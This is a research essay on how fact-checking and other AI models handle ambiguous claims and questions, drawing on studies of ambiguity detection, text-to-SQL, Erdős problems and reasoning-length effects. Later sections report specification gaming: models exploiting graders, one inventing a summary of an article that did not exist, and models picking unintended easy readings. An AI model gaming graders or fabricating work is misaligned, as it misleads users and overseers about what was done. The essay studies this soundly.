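Declining also has drawbacks. The claim stays in circulation without a warning, which benefits anyone who made it vague on purpose. And a system that is allowed to decline can avoid mistakes by refusing to answer anything difficult. The models tested on *MisleadQA*, for example, declined most questions once they were allowed to abstain.

A refusal does less damage if the checker explains it. For example, it could say, "This is too vague to check because the writer doesn't say which crimes, or since when." Readers then know that the claim gives them little to rely on, and the writer knows how to fix it. The checker can also add whatever it does know, such as the local figures for burglary and assault. Adding more brings the answer closer to reporting every reading, which is usually better when a claim has only a few. Refusing a verdict makes most sense for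 claims like the one about Ohio, where any short list of readings would be arbitrary.

### Asking about the Illinois claim

The claim that it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation would probably pass most of the filters. AFaCTA's prompt, for example, lists assertions of existing laws as a category of fact. But under the same prompt, a fact isn't verifiable if it lacks important details or people can interpret it differently, so a model could also reject the claim. AVeriTeC's annotators could have called it too vague only after two of them had disagreed about the verdict.

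With c set at 80%, and the plausibilities assumed earlier, the policy gives these results today, leaving the exemptions aside:

| What comes before the claim | T | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | ask |
| "My landlord secretly taped our phone call." | 90% | 10% | supported |
| "I put my phone on the table and pressed record, and my landlord told me to stop." | 15% | 85% | refuted |
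| "Everyone at the meeting agreed to be recorded, but my manager wouldn't allow it." | 3% | 97% | refuted |

If c were 90%, the checker would also ask in the third case. If nothing had come before the claim, the checker wouldn't have needed to ask in 2010, when T was 90%, or in mid-2014, when F was 100%.

The most useful question to ask a tenant who wants to record a phone call is whether everyone on the call will know about the recording. If everyone will know, the recording isn't secret and the eavesdropping law doesn't forbid it. If someone won't know and the call is private, recording it is generally a crime. A checker that can't ask, because the claim is in a public post, can give both answers and let readers pick the one that fits their call.

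## Do models notice several readings and say so?

A checker must notice more than one reading of a claim before it can list them, ask which one the user means or pick the most defensible. If it estimates what an audience will believe, it will in effect assume that any reading it missed misleads nobody. A checker that looks for the intended meaning may still be right if that is the first reading it thinks of, but it won't know when it is guessing. Noticing several readings doesn't help the user unless the checker mentions them.

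A model can have some of the abilities this requires without the others. It may recognise that a sentence is ambiguous when asked, evaluate each reading correctly when someone spells it out, or bring up a second reading unprompted, which is what users need. Most of the evidence comes from questions, database requests and programming tasks, and only a little from claims.

### Recognising ambiguity when asked

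Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. Su and Cardie asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous and, separately, asked them to answer it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, were already old when the study appeared in May 2026. Eight of the ten called 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous.

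That sounds respectable until one looks at the clear questions. The table shows five of the models, judging the questions without any search results.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 |
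| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 |

A model that called every question ambiguous would get 100% in the first column and a difference of zero. None of the ten models had a difference above 25 points, so "knowing" overstates what they did. Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels, since Lee and colleagues found clear questions among those that AmbigQA treats as ambiguous. But GPT-4o also called 65% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, even though annotators had written them to have only one reading.

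*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that models asked to find ambiguous software requirements also flagged complex requirements that were well defined, and had trouble locating the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings they tested. It agreed that a sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* used a language model to classify benchmark questions and found that between 16% and just over 50% were underspecified, depending on the benchmark. The true shares could be lower if that classifier also flagged well-specified questions.

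Su and Cardie also compared the reasons that models and people gave for calling a question ambiguous. Models too often cited two people or things sharing a name, and too rarely cited scope, meaning the level of detail. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with continents, fronts or single battles. This is a serious weakness in a fact-checker, because when a claim is true on one reading and false on another, the readings often differ in scope.

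### Answering without asking

When Su and Cardie simply gave the models the questions, clarifying questions were rare, appearing in 0.2% to 4.9% of responses to ambiguous questions, depending on the model. Refusals were even rarer. Claude Haiku produced clarifying questions most often, but it did so slightly more for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones (4.9%).

Adding Wikipedia passages made most of the models ask for clarification even less often. Reading had the opposite effect on AmbigQA's human annotators, who often discovered that a question was ambiguous only after reading several pages. The passages seem to have led the models to treat the question as answerable without establishing which reading was intended. A fact-checker nearly always retrieves evidence before giving a verdict, so it would usually work under the condition in which models asked least.

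But the study looked only for clarifying questions and refusals. If a model answered "Tbilisi, if you mean the country, or Atlanta, if you mean the US state", the response would count as a direct answer. So the results show that these models seldom asked for clarification, but not how often they mentioned a second reading in some other way.

### Three requests that differ in one choice

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, measured that directly with newer models. Text-to-SQL systems turn a request in ordinary language into a database query. The user often sees only the resulting number, which can look plausible even when the system has calculated something the user didn't mean.

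One of their requests asks for "the average rental price per day" of films. Suppose there are two films, one costing $6 for two days and the other $6 for six days. The first costs $3 a day and the second $1, so the average of the daily prices is:

(3 + 1) / 2 = $2.00

But one could also divide the average price by the average length of the rental:

6 / ((2 + 6) / 2) = 6 / 4 = $1.50

Both are reasonable, and the second gives more weight to long rentals. Choices like this have affected policy debates. A well-known study reported that economies with high public debt shrank by 0.1% a year. It averaged growth within each country first, so a country with a single high-debt year counted as much as one with many. With corrected data and every year counted equally, those economies grew by 2.2% a year.

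Xu and colleagues wrote three versions of each request, identical except for the choice:

- A specific request for the first calculation, such as the average of each film's daily price.
- A specific request for the second, such as the average price divided by the average duration.
- An open request that fits both, such as the average rental price per day.

A wrong answer to a specific request shows that the model can't do the calculation. If it gets both specific requests right but gives only one result for the open request, it could have calculated the other. If it raises the choice in response to a specific request, it has found an ambiguity that isn't there. Two of the researchers, who hadn't seen any model's answers, reviewed the 307 sets that passed automated checks and kept 232. The tests used the 204 of these that involved choices on which real benchmarks differ.

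The prompt told models to state any important assumption the request left open and to supply queries for other supported interpretations. The table shows how often each model returned both results for the open request, counting only the sets where it answered both specific requests correctly.

| Model | Returned both results |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
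| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

When a model left out one of the two calculations, it usually got that calculation right when asked for it alone (in 72% to 94% of cases, depending on the model). The models were much better at not raising false alarms. None called a settled choice open in more than one of 204 responses, a far lower rate than in Su and Cardie's study, though the task was different.

How often the models gave both results also depended on the kind of choice. Sonnet gave both for 68% of the sets about how to average, but for only one of the 22 about ties, where a request for the highest value could mean one row or every row that shares it. Nothing in the wording of such a request hints at the ambiguity. The models usually gave both versions for cutoffs, where most requests did hint at it by giving a value "as the cutoff" without saying whether to include it.

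Xu and colleagues conclude that the gap lies in reporting the second reading rather than computing it. That is correct, but a model can fail to report a reading either because it noticed the reading and left it out or because it never noticed it. Being able to divide an average price by an average duration when told to doesn't show that a model noticed the open request might mean that. Sometimes the model clearly had noticed. Among the sets where a model named the choice and could compute both results, it still gave only one result in 10% to 65% of those sets, depending on the model. In other cases the second reading may never have come up. Saparina and Lapata, who trained a model to list readings, found that reasoning models often circled around one interpretation without considering others. An instruction to mention alternatives therefore helps only if the model looks for them.

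### Benchmarks that reward one convention

Standard text-to-SQL benchmarks can't show whether a model chose one reading without saying so, because they compare each answer with a single reference. In BIRD, a large benchmark of this kind, the reference answer to "Who is the tallest superhero?" is one hero, although two tie for the greatest height. Another question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference answer is 2,260, which counts transactions. Counting each account once gives 55.

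Xu and colleagues found 156 BIRD development questions, one in ten, whose answer depends on which choice one makes. They then tested the four models on 79 questions for which two of the researchers had judged both readings valid. The models were right 25% of the time by BIRD's scoring and 57% of the time when either reading counted. A model that answered 55 to the North Bohemia question was wrong only in that its reading differed from that of the person who wrote the reference answer.

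The convention for handling ties also depends on who wrote the question. When several rows tie, BIRD's reference queries usually return one, but in two older collections included in Spider, another benchmark, only 21 of 247 do. A model that always follows one convention can therefore score well on some questions and badly on others with similar wording. Pointing out the choice doesn't improve its score on either kind.

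### Deciding first, then answering

If models can usually do both calculations, a system might get more of them by making the search for readings a separate step. Xu and colleagues call their version Decide-Then-Answer:

1. One call to the model lists the interpretations of the request and writes each out as a full request with a single meaning.
2. If there is only one, the model answers it and stops. Otherwise, a separate call answers each, up to four.
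3. The system runs all the queries and merges any that give identical results.
4. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

The table shows how many of 111 open requests got both results under four methods.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, with its interpretation stated | 0 | 0 |
| One call that may return several answers | 64 | 47 |
| Three such calls, combined | 72 | 60 |
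| Decide-Then-Answer | 78 | 62 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise Decide-Then-Answer's gain over giving a single answer, 63 percentage points across the two models, because current commercial assistants give only one. But a method limited to one answer can never return two, so this comparison favours any method that can. The fairer comparison is with a single call that may return several answers. Decide-Then-Answer gains 13 or 14 points over that call, using about two and a half times as many calls, and also gives fewer wrong answers to specific requests. On AMBROSIA, a separate benchmark of requests with ambiguous wording, it found every reading for only 32 and 37 of 90 ambiguous questions.

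They also used a simulated user, who had one meaning in mind, to compare showing the alternatives straight away with asking a question first. Showing the alternatives saved 35 user turns per 100 requests on AMBROSIA and 41 on their own tests, and slightly more conversations ended with the right answer. But only 20 of every 100 AMBROSIA requests in this comparison were ambiguous, so at least 15 of the 35 turns saved must have been answers to needless questions about clear requests. A system that asked more selectively would narrow the gap. The simulated user also always recognised the intended calculation, whereas a real person shown $2.00 and $1.50 may not know which one they wanted.

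Their last experiment compared two ways of using the meaning a user had chosen. The system either added the choice to the original request as one extra clause or had the model rewrite everything as a standalone question, which is a form of decontextualisation. The extra clause led to a correct query 80.7% of the time, 10.5 percentage points more often than the rewrite. Rewriting seldom lost the user's choice, but it often lost something else, such as a formula or a column. A fact-checker that has worked out which reading the user means would probably do better to add that reading to the original claim than to write a new one.

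### Why repeated attempts can all agree

Another way to find ambiguity is to run the model several times and see whether the answers differ. Several programming tools do this. If ten attempts at a task produce programs that behave differently, the tool treats the description as unclear and asks the user about the difference.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested three models, the strongest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 378 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. An earlier study by Papadakis and others had deliberately made the task descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on the same inputs. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically.

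Programs can agree with each other and still not do what the user wanted. For 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, all ten programs agreed and failed the original tests, compared with 10% to 16% of the unaltered tasks. In one unaltered task, the user wants the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Sonnet's programs all returned the largest number, but the tests expected the largest whole number. A tool that looks for disagreement would have found none and returned the program without asking the user a question.

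These rates depend on the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, making the descriptions less clear hardly changed how often the models agreed on a wrong program. Its problems include example inputs and outputs, which partly make up for missing details. Richter and Papadakis also saw only the finished programs, so they can't tell whether a model never considered another reading or considered it and left it out.

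More attempts help only slowly. If a second reading turns up in a share q of attempts, the chance of missing it in k independent attempts is:

(1 − q)^k

If a reading turns up in 10% of attempts, ten attempts have about a 35% chance of missing it (0.9^10). If it turns up in 1%, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 300 attempts. More attempts don't help if the model never produces the reading. Xu and colleagues had a similar result with databases. Five plain attempts contained both calculations for at most 14 of 55 requests with any model tested, while a single response from Sonnet contained both for 34 when the prompt asked for assumptions and alternatives.

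Repeated verdicts are an even weaker signal than repeated programs, because different readings can share a verdict. A checker that took the Illinois claim as r2 on five attempts and as r3 on the other five would return "refuted" ten times, with no sign that it had switched readings or that r1 is true. Disagreement between verdicts is also harder to interpret, because the checker may have found different evidence on different attempts.

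### From questions and queries to claims

The test closest to verification is in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026), which studied questions about Indian mutual funds, such as "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" Two plans of this fund hold the same investments but charge different fees, so over the same three years one returned 14.72% a year and the other 13.97%. An assistant that gives either figure without naming the plan has chosen one reading without saying so, and a check against the data will still confirm the figure.

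Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge answers to questions about data. It was given the question, the answer, the data and a description of what each data field measured, but not what the user had meant. It rejected every answer that put the wrong label on a figure. But it passed 42 of the 52 answers to vague questions that were true on a reading the user hadn't meant and didn't state that reading. Those passes were understandable, because the judge's instructions were to decide whether the response answered the question as asked. Instructions that required an answer to state its reading might have caught more, but the researchers didn't try that.

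The same researchers found that recent models mention a choice when the alternatives are in front of them. Eleven models answered questions using tables that labelled both plans, or questions that left open whether someone had invested all at once or monthly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named the open choice every time, and five of the other models gave 140 of the 149 answers that didn't mention it. (Opus and Sol also classified the answers, and only those they classified the same way counted, which may have improved their own results.) But when models saw only one figure with an unclear label, seven of eight gave wrong answers 69% to 90% of the time. The eighth, GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly pointed out the problem or asked about it.

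Whether a fact-checker notices a second reading may depend heavily on what its search finds. If the search on the Illinois claim turns up only a page from 2012, the findings on databases suggest that the model shouldn't be relied on to think of another reading itself.

Few studies have tested this directly on claims. In an early test, Liu and colleagues used 200 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had investigated. They generated five paraphrases of each claim and had a small classifier decide whether the claim supported each paraphrase, contradicted it or did neither. The method flagged a claim as ambiguous if more than one label fitted any of its paraphrases. One such claim was "When President Obama was elected, the market crashed", which suggests that the election caused the crash without stating it. The method flagged 88.8% of the claims whose fact-checks had discussed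 an ambiguity, but only 12.4% of the claims it flagged were in that group. Some of the others were ambiguous in ways the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned, such as whether "on his very first day in office" described when Donald Trump would say something or when he would require it. The method's flags were therefore right more than 12.4% of the time, though nobody counted how much more.

Most tests of fact-checking models don't let a model report a second reading. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) combined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each pairing a statement with a document. They found 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%), even though they had first used a model to remove statements that were unclear on their own and then inspected only a fifth of the rest by hand. The models could answer only that the document supported the statement or that it didn't, so a model that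 found two readings couldn't report both, and could lose marks for choosing the one the annotators hadn't. Even a label for mixed evidence may not help much. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), models working on AVeriTeC had such a label but still chose "refutes" too often.

The weakness of repeated attempts should carry over to claims, since it follows from a model favouring one reading, whatever the subject. The exact rates, such as 58% for Sonnet, probably won't carry over, because most of them concern ties, counts and averages. Claims might even be harder than questions, because a request for a verdict invites a single word rather than an explanation, and the system may have been built to accept only one-word answers.

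The three-request design would work for claims with little change. A tester could give a checker these three:

- "It is illegal in Illinois to secretly record a private conversation without anyone's consent."
- "It is illegal in Illinois to record any conversation, even if everyone consents."
- "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation."

Leaving the exemptions aside, the checker should support the first claim and refute the second, without mentioning the alternative reading of either. For the third, it should give both verdicts and say which reading each belongs to. The score has to include this explanation, so that a checker can't pass the third test just by returning both verdicts.

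## Do models choose the reading that is easiest to answer or grade?

When a model is asked the same ambiguous question ten times, it often settles on the same reading every time, so something must favour that reading. If the model picks the reading most people have in mind, it will usually do little harm by not mentioning the others, but if it picks the easiest reading, it will go wrong mostly on hard questions, where people most need help.

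There are at least five hypotheses about which reading a model favours:

- The easiest to answer: the reading on which the model is most likely to reach a correct result.
- The easiest to grade: the reading on which a person or program can most reliably recognise a right answer.
- The most literal: the reading that stays closest to what the words state.
- The most conventional: the reading that people in a field, or the authors of a dataset, normally use.
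- The most probable: the reading that most people would have in mind in the context.

These are hard to tell apart because they often predict the same behaviour. The claim "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation" can be about secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent (r1), any recording without everyone's consent (r2), or any recording at all (r3). If the claim has no context, the hypotheses predict these choices:

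| Hypothesis | Reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest to answer | r3 | One example of a legal recording refutes it. |
| Easiest to grade | r2 or r3 | If the answer key says "refuted", either earns the mark. |
| Most literal | r3 | The sentence mentions no conditions. |
| Most conventional | r2 | Many summaries of recording law mention only consent. |
| Most probable | r1 | The earlier example gave it a plausibility of 60%. |

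A model that answers "refuted" therefore fits four of the five hypotheses.

Ease of answering and ease of grading differ more clearly in other cases. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of unsolved mathematical problems, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) discuss problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph, that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Anyone can answer "Is this a good novel?", but no program can grade the answer reliably. Convention and probability can also differ. For example, a database benchmark may handle ties in a way that its users wouldn't expect.

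### Seven hundred unsolved problems

The best-known evidence for the first hypothesis comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tried an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 that the website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report the results. Aletheia writes a solution, checks it in a separate step and revises it until the check succeeds or the attempts run out. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them:

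| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but on an unintended reading | 50 |
| Correct on the intended reading | 13 |
| Ambiguous, so neither correct nor incorrect | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those settled a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, and often a trivial one. The slowest step was working out whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, which took longer than checking the proofs. During that step, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five, although the mathematics in them was sound.

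Feng and colleagues attribute some of the misreadings to flawed statements, where the website or Erdős himself had left something out or copied it wrongly. They attribute more of them to missing definitions. Bloom's website explains its conventions, but nobody had passed these on to Aletheia, so it had to guess between standard meanings of technical terms. "Convolution", for example, can mean combining terms whose positions add up to a given number or terms whose positions multiply to it. For the number 6, the first definition pairs the terms in positions 2 and 4, while the second pairs those in positions 2 and 3.

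According to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, the agent tends to misread an ambiguous question in the way that is "easiest to answer", even when an expert would see at once that nobody meant it that way. This is a stronger claim, since a missing definition explains why the agent had to guess but not why it would favor easy readings. The team connects this tendency with specification gaming, in which a model scores well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. Their observation deserves some weight because they had read many of the agent's answers, but they didn't run an experiment that compared easy and hard readings of the same problem.

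### Why the correct answers can mislead

The 50 misreadings are weaker evidence of a preference than they look, because the researchers counted readings only among correct answers. Any agent solves easy questions more often than hard ones, so easy readings will be common among its correct answers even if it rarely chooses them. Suppose Aletheia had taken an easy, unintended reading of 10% of the problems and solved 70% of those, and had taken the intended reading of the other 90% and solved 2%:

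correct on the easy reading: 700 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 49

correct on the intended reading: 700 × 0.90 × 0.02 ≈ 13

These counts are almost exactly the real ones, even though this imaginary agent chose the intended reading nine times out of ten. The rates are invented, so they don't show that Aletheia had no preference. To measure any preference, mathematicians would need to record which reading Aletheia attempted for all 700 problems, including the ones it failed to solve.

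Automated provers show that this kind of selection happens in practice. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A Lean statement has only one meaning, so a prover has no reading to choose. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements in the library. When the maintainers inspect its successes, they mostly find that someone wrote the statement incorrectly and that the incorrect version was easier to settle than the intended one.

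The maintainers have fixed 291 statements that didn't match what mathematicians meant. They sort such errors by where the fault lies:

1. Translation: the original text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version doesn't match it.
2. Underspecified: the original is accurate but omits a detail, which the person writing the Lean version has to supply.
3. Source: the original itself doesn't express what its author intended.

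At least 83% of the fixed errors were in translation. The other two kinds of error are closer to the problem with ambiguous claims, since the fault is in the ordinary-language text. For example, Erdős problem 978 needed several extra conditions, which people discovered only by repeatedly trying to formalise it. Mathematicians often exclude trivial cases without saying so, because their readers will do the same.

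However, errors in a statement don't usually make it easier. An audit of 100 statements in the library found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as before, four had become impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. If the errors on Bloom's website were similar, most would have produced no correct answer, and the few that made a problem easier would account for many of the agent's apparent successes.

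Sometimes the agent had no better reading available. Problem 75 asks about an infinite network of points and links, and Erdős left out a limit on the number of points when he published one form of it. Aletheia found an example that met the printed conditions but had more points than the limit would have allowed. Finding it took mathematical work, and nothing in the printed problem indicated that the example was too big.

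Aletheia also made fewer misreadings when the problems were better prepared. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues ran it twice, each time with a different underlying model, on ten research problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not published. Each run produced answers to the same six problems. Experts judged that only one of the twelve answers was based on a misinterpretation of its problem, and the other run had answered that problem correctly. Clearer statements could explain the improvement, but so could stronger models, and the sample is tiny.

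### Erdős problem 728

Problem 728 shows how far apart a literal reading and the intended one can be. It involves factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n while a! × b! still divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly. Take n = 10 and b = 5:

| a | a + b − n | n! × (a + b − n)! divided by a! × b! | Divides exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 42 | yes |
| 7 | 2 | 12 | yes |
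| 8 | 3 | 4.5 | no |

Erdős wanted to know whether the excess could be as large as a multiple of log n. The website's version required the excess to be large enough, but did nothing to keep it from being far larger. That left a loophole, because one can simply set b equal to n. The excess is then a, and the condition becomes:

a! × n! divides n! × a!

The two sides are the same number, so the condition always holds, and a can be arbitrarily large. Read literally, the problem has a one-line answer. A note in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, which gives a Lean version of the problem, calls the website's wording trivial for this sort of reason and adds an upper limit on the excess.

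Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains how AI solved the harder version. The result requires both a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for some ε between 0 and ½, which rules out setting b equal to n. It states that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many a, b and n that satisfy the divisibility condition and also:

C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n

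The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, as in the table, where m is 5. The condition then reduces to whether one binomial coefficient divides another:

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m)

Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. A counting argument then shows that, for every sufficiently large M, at least one m between M and 2M produces enough carries for every prime at once.

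On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a first proof, which a system called Aristotle had written in Lean based on an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the problem, but the website's statement of the problem was vague. Members of the site's forum discussed what Erdős had meant and decided that the proof was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed on. It could, and Aristotle completed the second proof on 6 January. According to Sothanaphan, this was the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully solved by AI working autonomously.

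GPT-5.2 Pro was evidently able to solve the intended problem, since it did so within two days of the first announcement, after people told it which problem that was. Checking the first proof in Lean could not have revealed the mismatch, because Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement. Bad wording had affected human work on the problem too. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the AI solution was the first to address the problem explicitly partly because the original wording allowed unwanted trivial solutions.

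### Solving harder problems doesn't remove the ambiguity

The study of 700 problems used a model from November 2025, so its 13 successes are weak evidence of what AI can solve now. AI has since solved problems 90, 146 and 183, all famous in their fields. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved problem 90, the unit distance conjecture. Bloom had previously criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, but he and Adamczewski call the solutions to these three famous problems a "watershed moment".

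They also chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none. This tests ability better than the earlier study did because a system can't score by answering an easier question. Where a problem could be read in several ways, Bloom chose the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

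Ambiguity can still matter after a strong system has done the mathematics. Problem 741 concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. This share may keep rising and falling as one counts further, so density has several definitions. Exact density exists only if the share settles down, upper density is the highest level the share keeps returning to, and lower density is the lowest. A Google DeepMind agent disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density is still open. An accurate report would have to give the status under all three definitions.

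### Thinking longer and reading more literally

The mathematical cases don't separate easy readings from literal ones, since the loophole in problem 728 was both. An October 2026 experiment in *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because both of its readings take little work to answer. It studied the implicatures from "some" to "not all" and from "or" to "not both".

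The researchers told each model that a speaker had said "Some boys play" and asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believed "Not all boys play". "Yes" follows from the everyday reading of "some", and "no" from the literal one. They kept each model's weights fixed and changed only how much it reasoned before answering, so any difference in its answers came from the extra reasoning.

Of 40 open reasoning models, 30 read the word "some", the word "or", or both more literally when they thought for longer. Four became less literal, five showed no significant change, and one became more literal only when the options were "yes" and "no". The researchers also asked a question with three possible answers about whether the everyday conclusion follows from the sentence. For each format, the table shows the percentage-point change in the share of everyday readings when models thought for longer.

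| Model | "Some", yes or no | "Or", yes or no | "Some", three-way | "Or", three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | −15.6 |

Thinking made GPT-5 more literal in both formats, while Claude became either more literal or less literal depending on how the researchers asked. DeepSeek-V4 was a clearer exception, as thinking raised its everyday readings of "some" by 8.9 points in one version and 16.9 in another.

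The models did not become more literal about everything. In Qwen3-8B, longer thinking improved accuracy by 10.7 points on figurative language, 17.5 on indirect answers to questions and 22.2 on what sentences presuppose. Those tasks require context, whereas "some" and "or" have fixed meanings in logic ("some" means "at least one"). The models may therefore have been following the conventions of logic and mathematics, which would support the fourth hypothesis as much as the third.

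Kou and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. With no reasoning at all, Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time. The rate rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and fell to 1.1% by the end of the reasoning. In about two thirds of its attempts, the model gave the everyday reading at some early point and the literal one at the end. The larger Qwen3-32B showed only the fall. So models often seem to have the everyday reading available and then drop it.

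This affects how models fact-check claims such as "Some of the patients recovered" when all of them did. A model that thinks for longer is more likely to call the claim true without mentioning that it suggests some patients did not recover. That verdict would suit a checker following the literal policy, but not one concerned with what readers will believe.

### Where in training the literal reading appears

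Models may read "some" as logicians do because developers trained them mainly on tasks with checkable answers. To find the stage at which this literal reading became the default, Kou and colleagues tested saved versions of several models without letting them think before answering.

In OLMo-3, the share of everyday readings of "some" fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after developers trained the model to imitate written reasoning. In Tülu-3, it fell from 46.2% to 14.1% after preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It stayed at 14.1% after the next stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

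The rest of the evidence on checkable answers is mixed. OLMo-2's figure fell further, from 37.2% to 24.4%, during training on such answers, and OLMo-3 also became more literal during the last stage of its reinforcement learning. But when developers applied reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the original OLMo-3, without the imitation stage, its figure was 78.2%, slightly higher than at the start. If checkable answers alone made models literal, it should have fallen. These comparisons can't isolate the cause because the saved versions differed in several aspects of their training.

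### How grading could create a preference

There is still a good theoretical reason to expect grading to matter in reinforcement learning. Let sᵢ be the chance that the model reaches a right answer on reading i, and gᵢ the chance that the grader accepts a right answer on that reading. If wrong answers earn nothing, then:

expected reward for answering on reading i = sᵢ × gᵢ

Suppose a model solves the intended reading of a problem 5% of the time and the grader always accepts a right answer to it. The expected reward is 0.05. If the model solves an easier reading 90% of the time and the grader accepts that answer 20% of the time, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Training would favour the easier reading, even though the grader usually rejects answers to it.

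Which reading a model learns to prefer would depend on the grader. A program that checks only whether a proof is valid, and not whether it answers the intended question, accepts a correct answer on any reading, so every gᵢ is 1 and the model does best on the reading that is easiest to answer. An answer key with one entry accepts only the reading of the person who wrote it, so training pushes the model towards that person's conventions. Neither grader rewards the model for mentioning a second reading. Many graders would also mark a clarifying question as wrong, because it contains no answer to compare with the key.

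The choice of training problems could also matter. Developers who need automatic grading will pick problems with definite answers and tend to drop any whose wording allows two answers. A model trained on the rest gets little practice at noticing that a question is ambiguous. Feng and colleagues raise a related possibility to explain why Aletheia often spotted flaws in its own solutions once it checked them in a separate step. Training may have encouraged the underlying model to guess or bluff, though this is only one of their two explanations.

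*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that training of this kind makes models exploit graders. In each of its eight settings, a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, the model had to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. The prompt said a program would check only whether every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

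They compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, one model was a version of the other with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning. The version with extra training gamed its instructions more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because so much of the training had involved code. Giving models a way to withdraw from a task, or telling them not to exploit a particular weakness, reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

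Some of the increase may reflect ability, since the less trained models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it. The settings also didn't offer two reasonable readings. For example, nobody could sincerely interpret "summarise this article" as a request to make one up. The closest case was a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong output. Models could follow the description or satisfy the test, and those that satisfied the test put the grader ahead of the user's words. Choosing the reading that a grader will accept would be similar, but the experiment doesn't show that models do this.

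### A test that varies only the grading

None of these studies changed how easily a grader could recognise a right answer while keeping everything else about the readings the same. Xu and colleagues' database requests would suit such a test. In one about rental prices, for example, a model could either average the films' daily prices or divide one average by another. Researchers could keep only requests for which people choose each calculation about equally often and a model does both equally well when told which to use.

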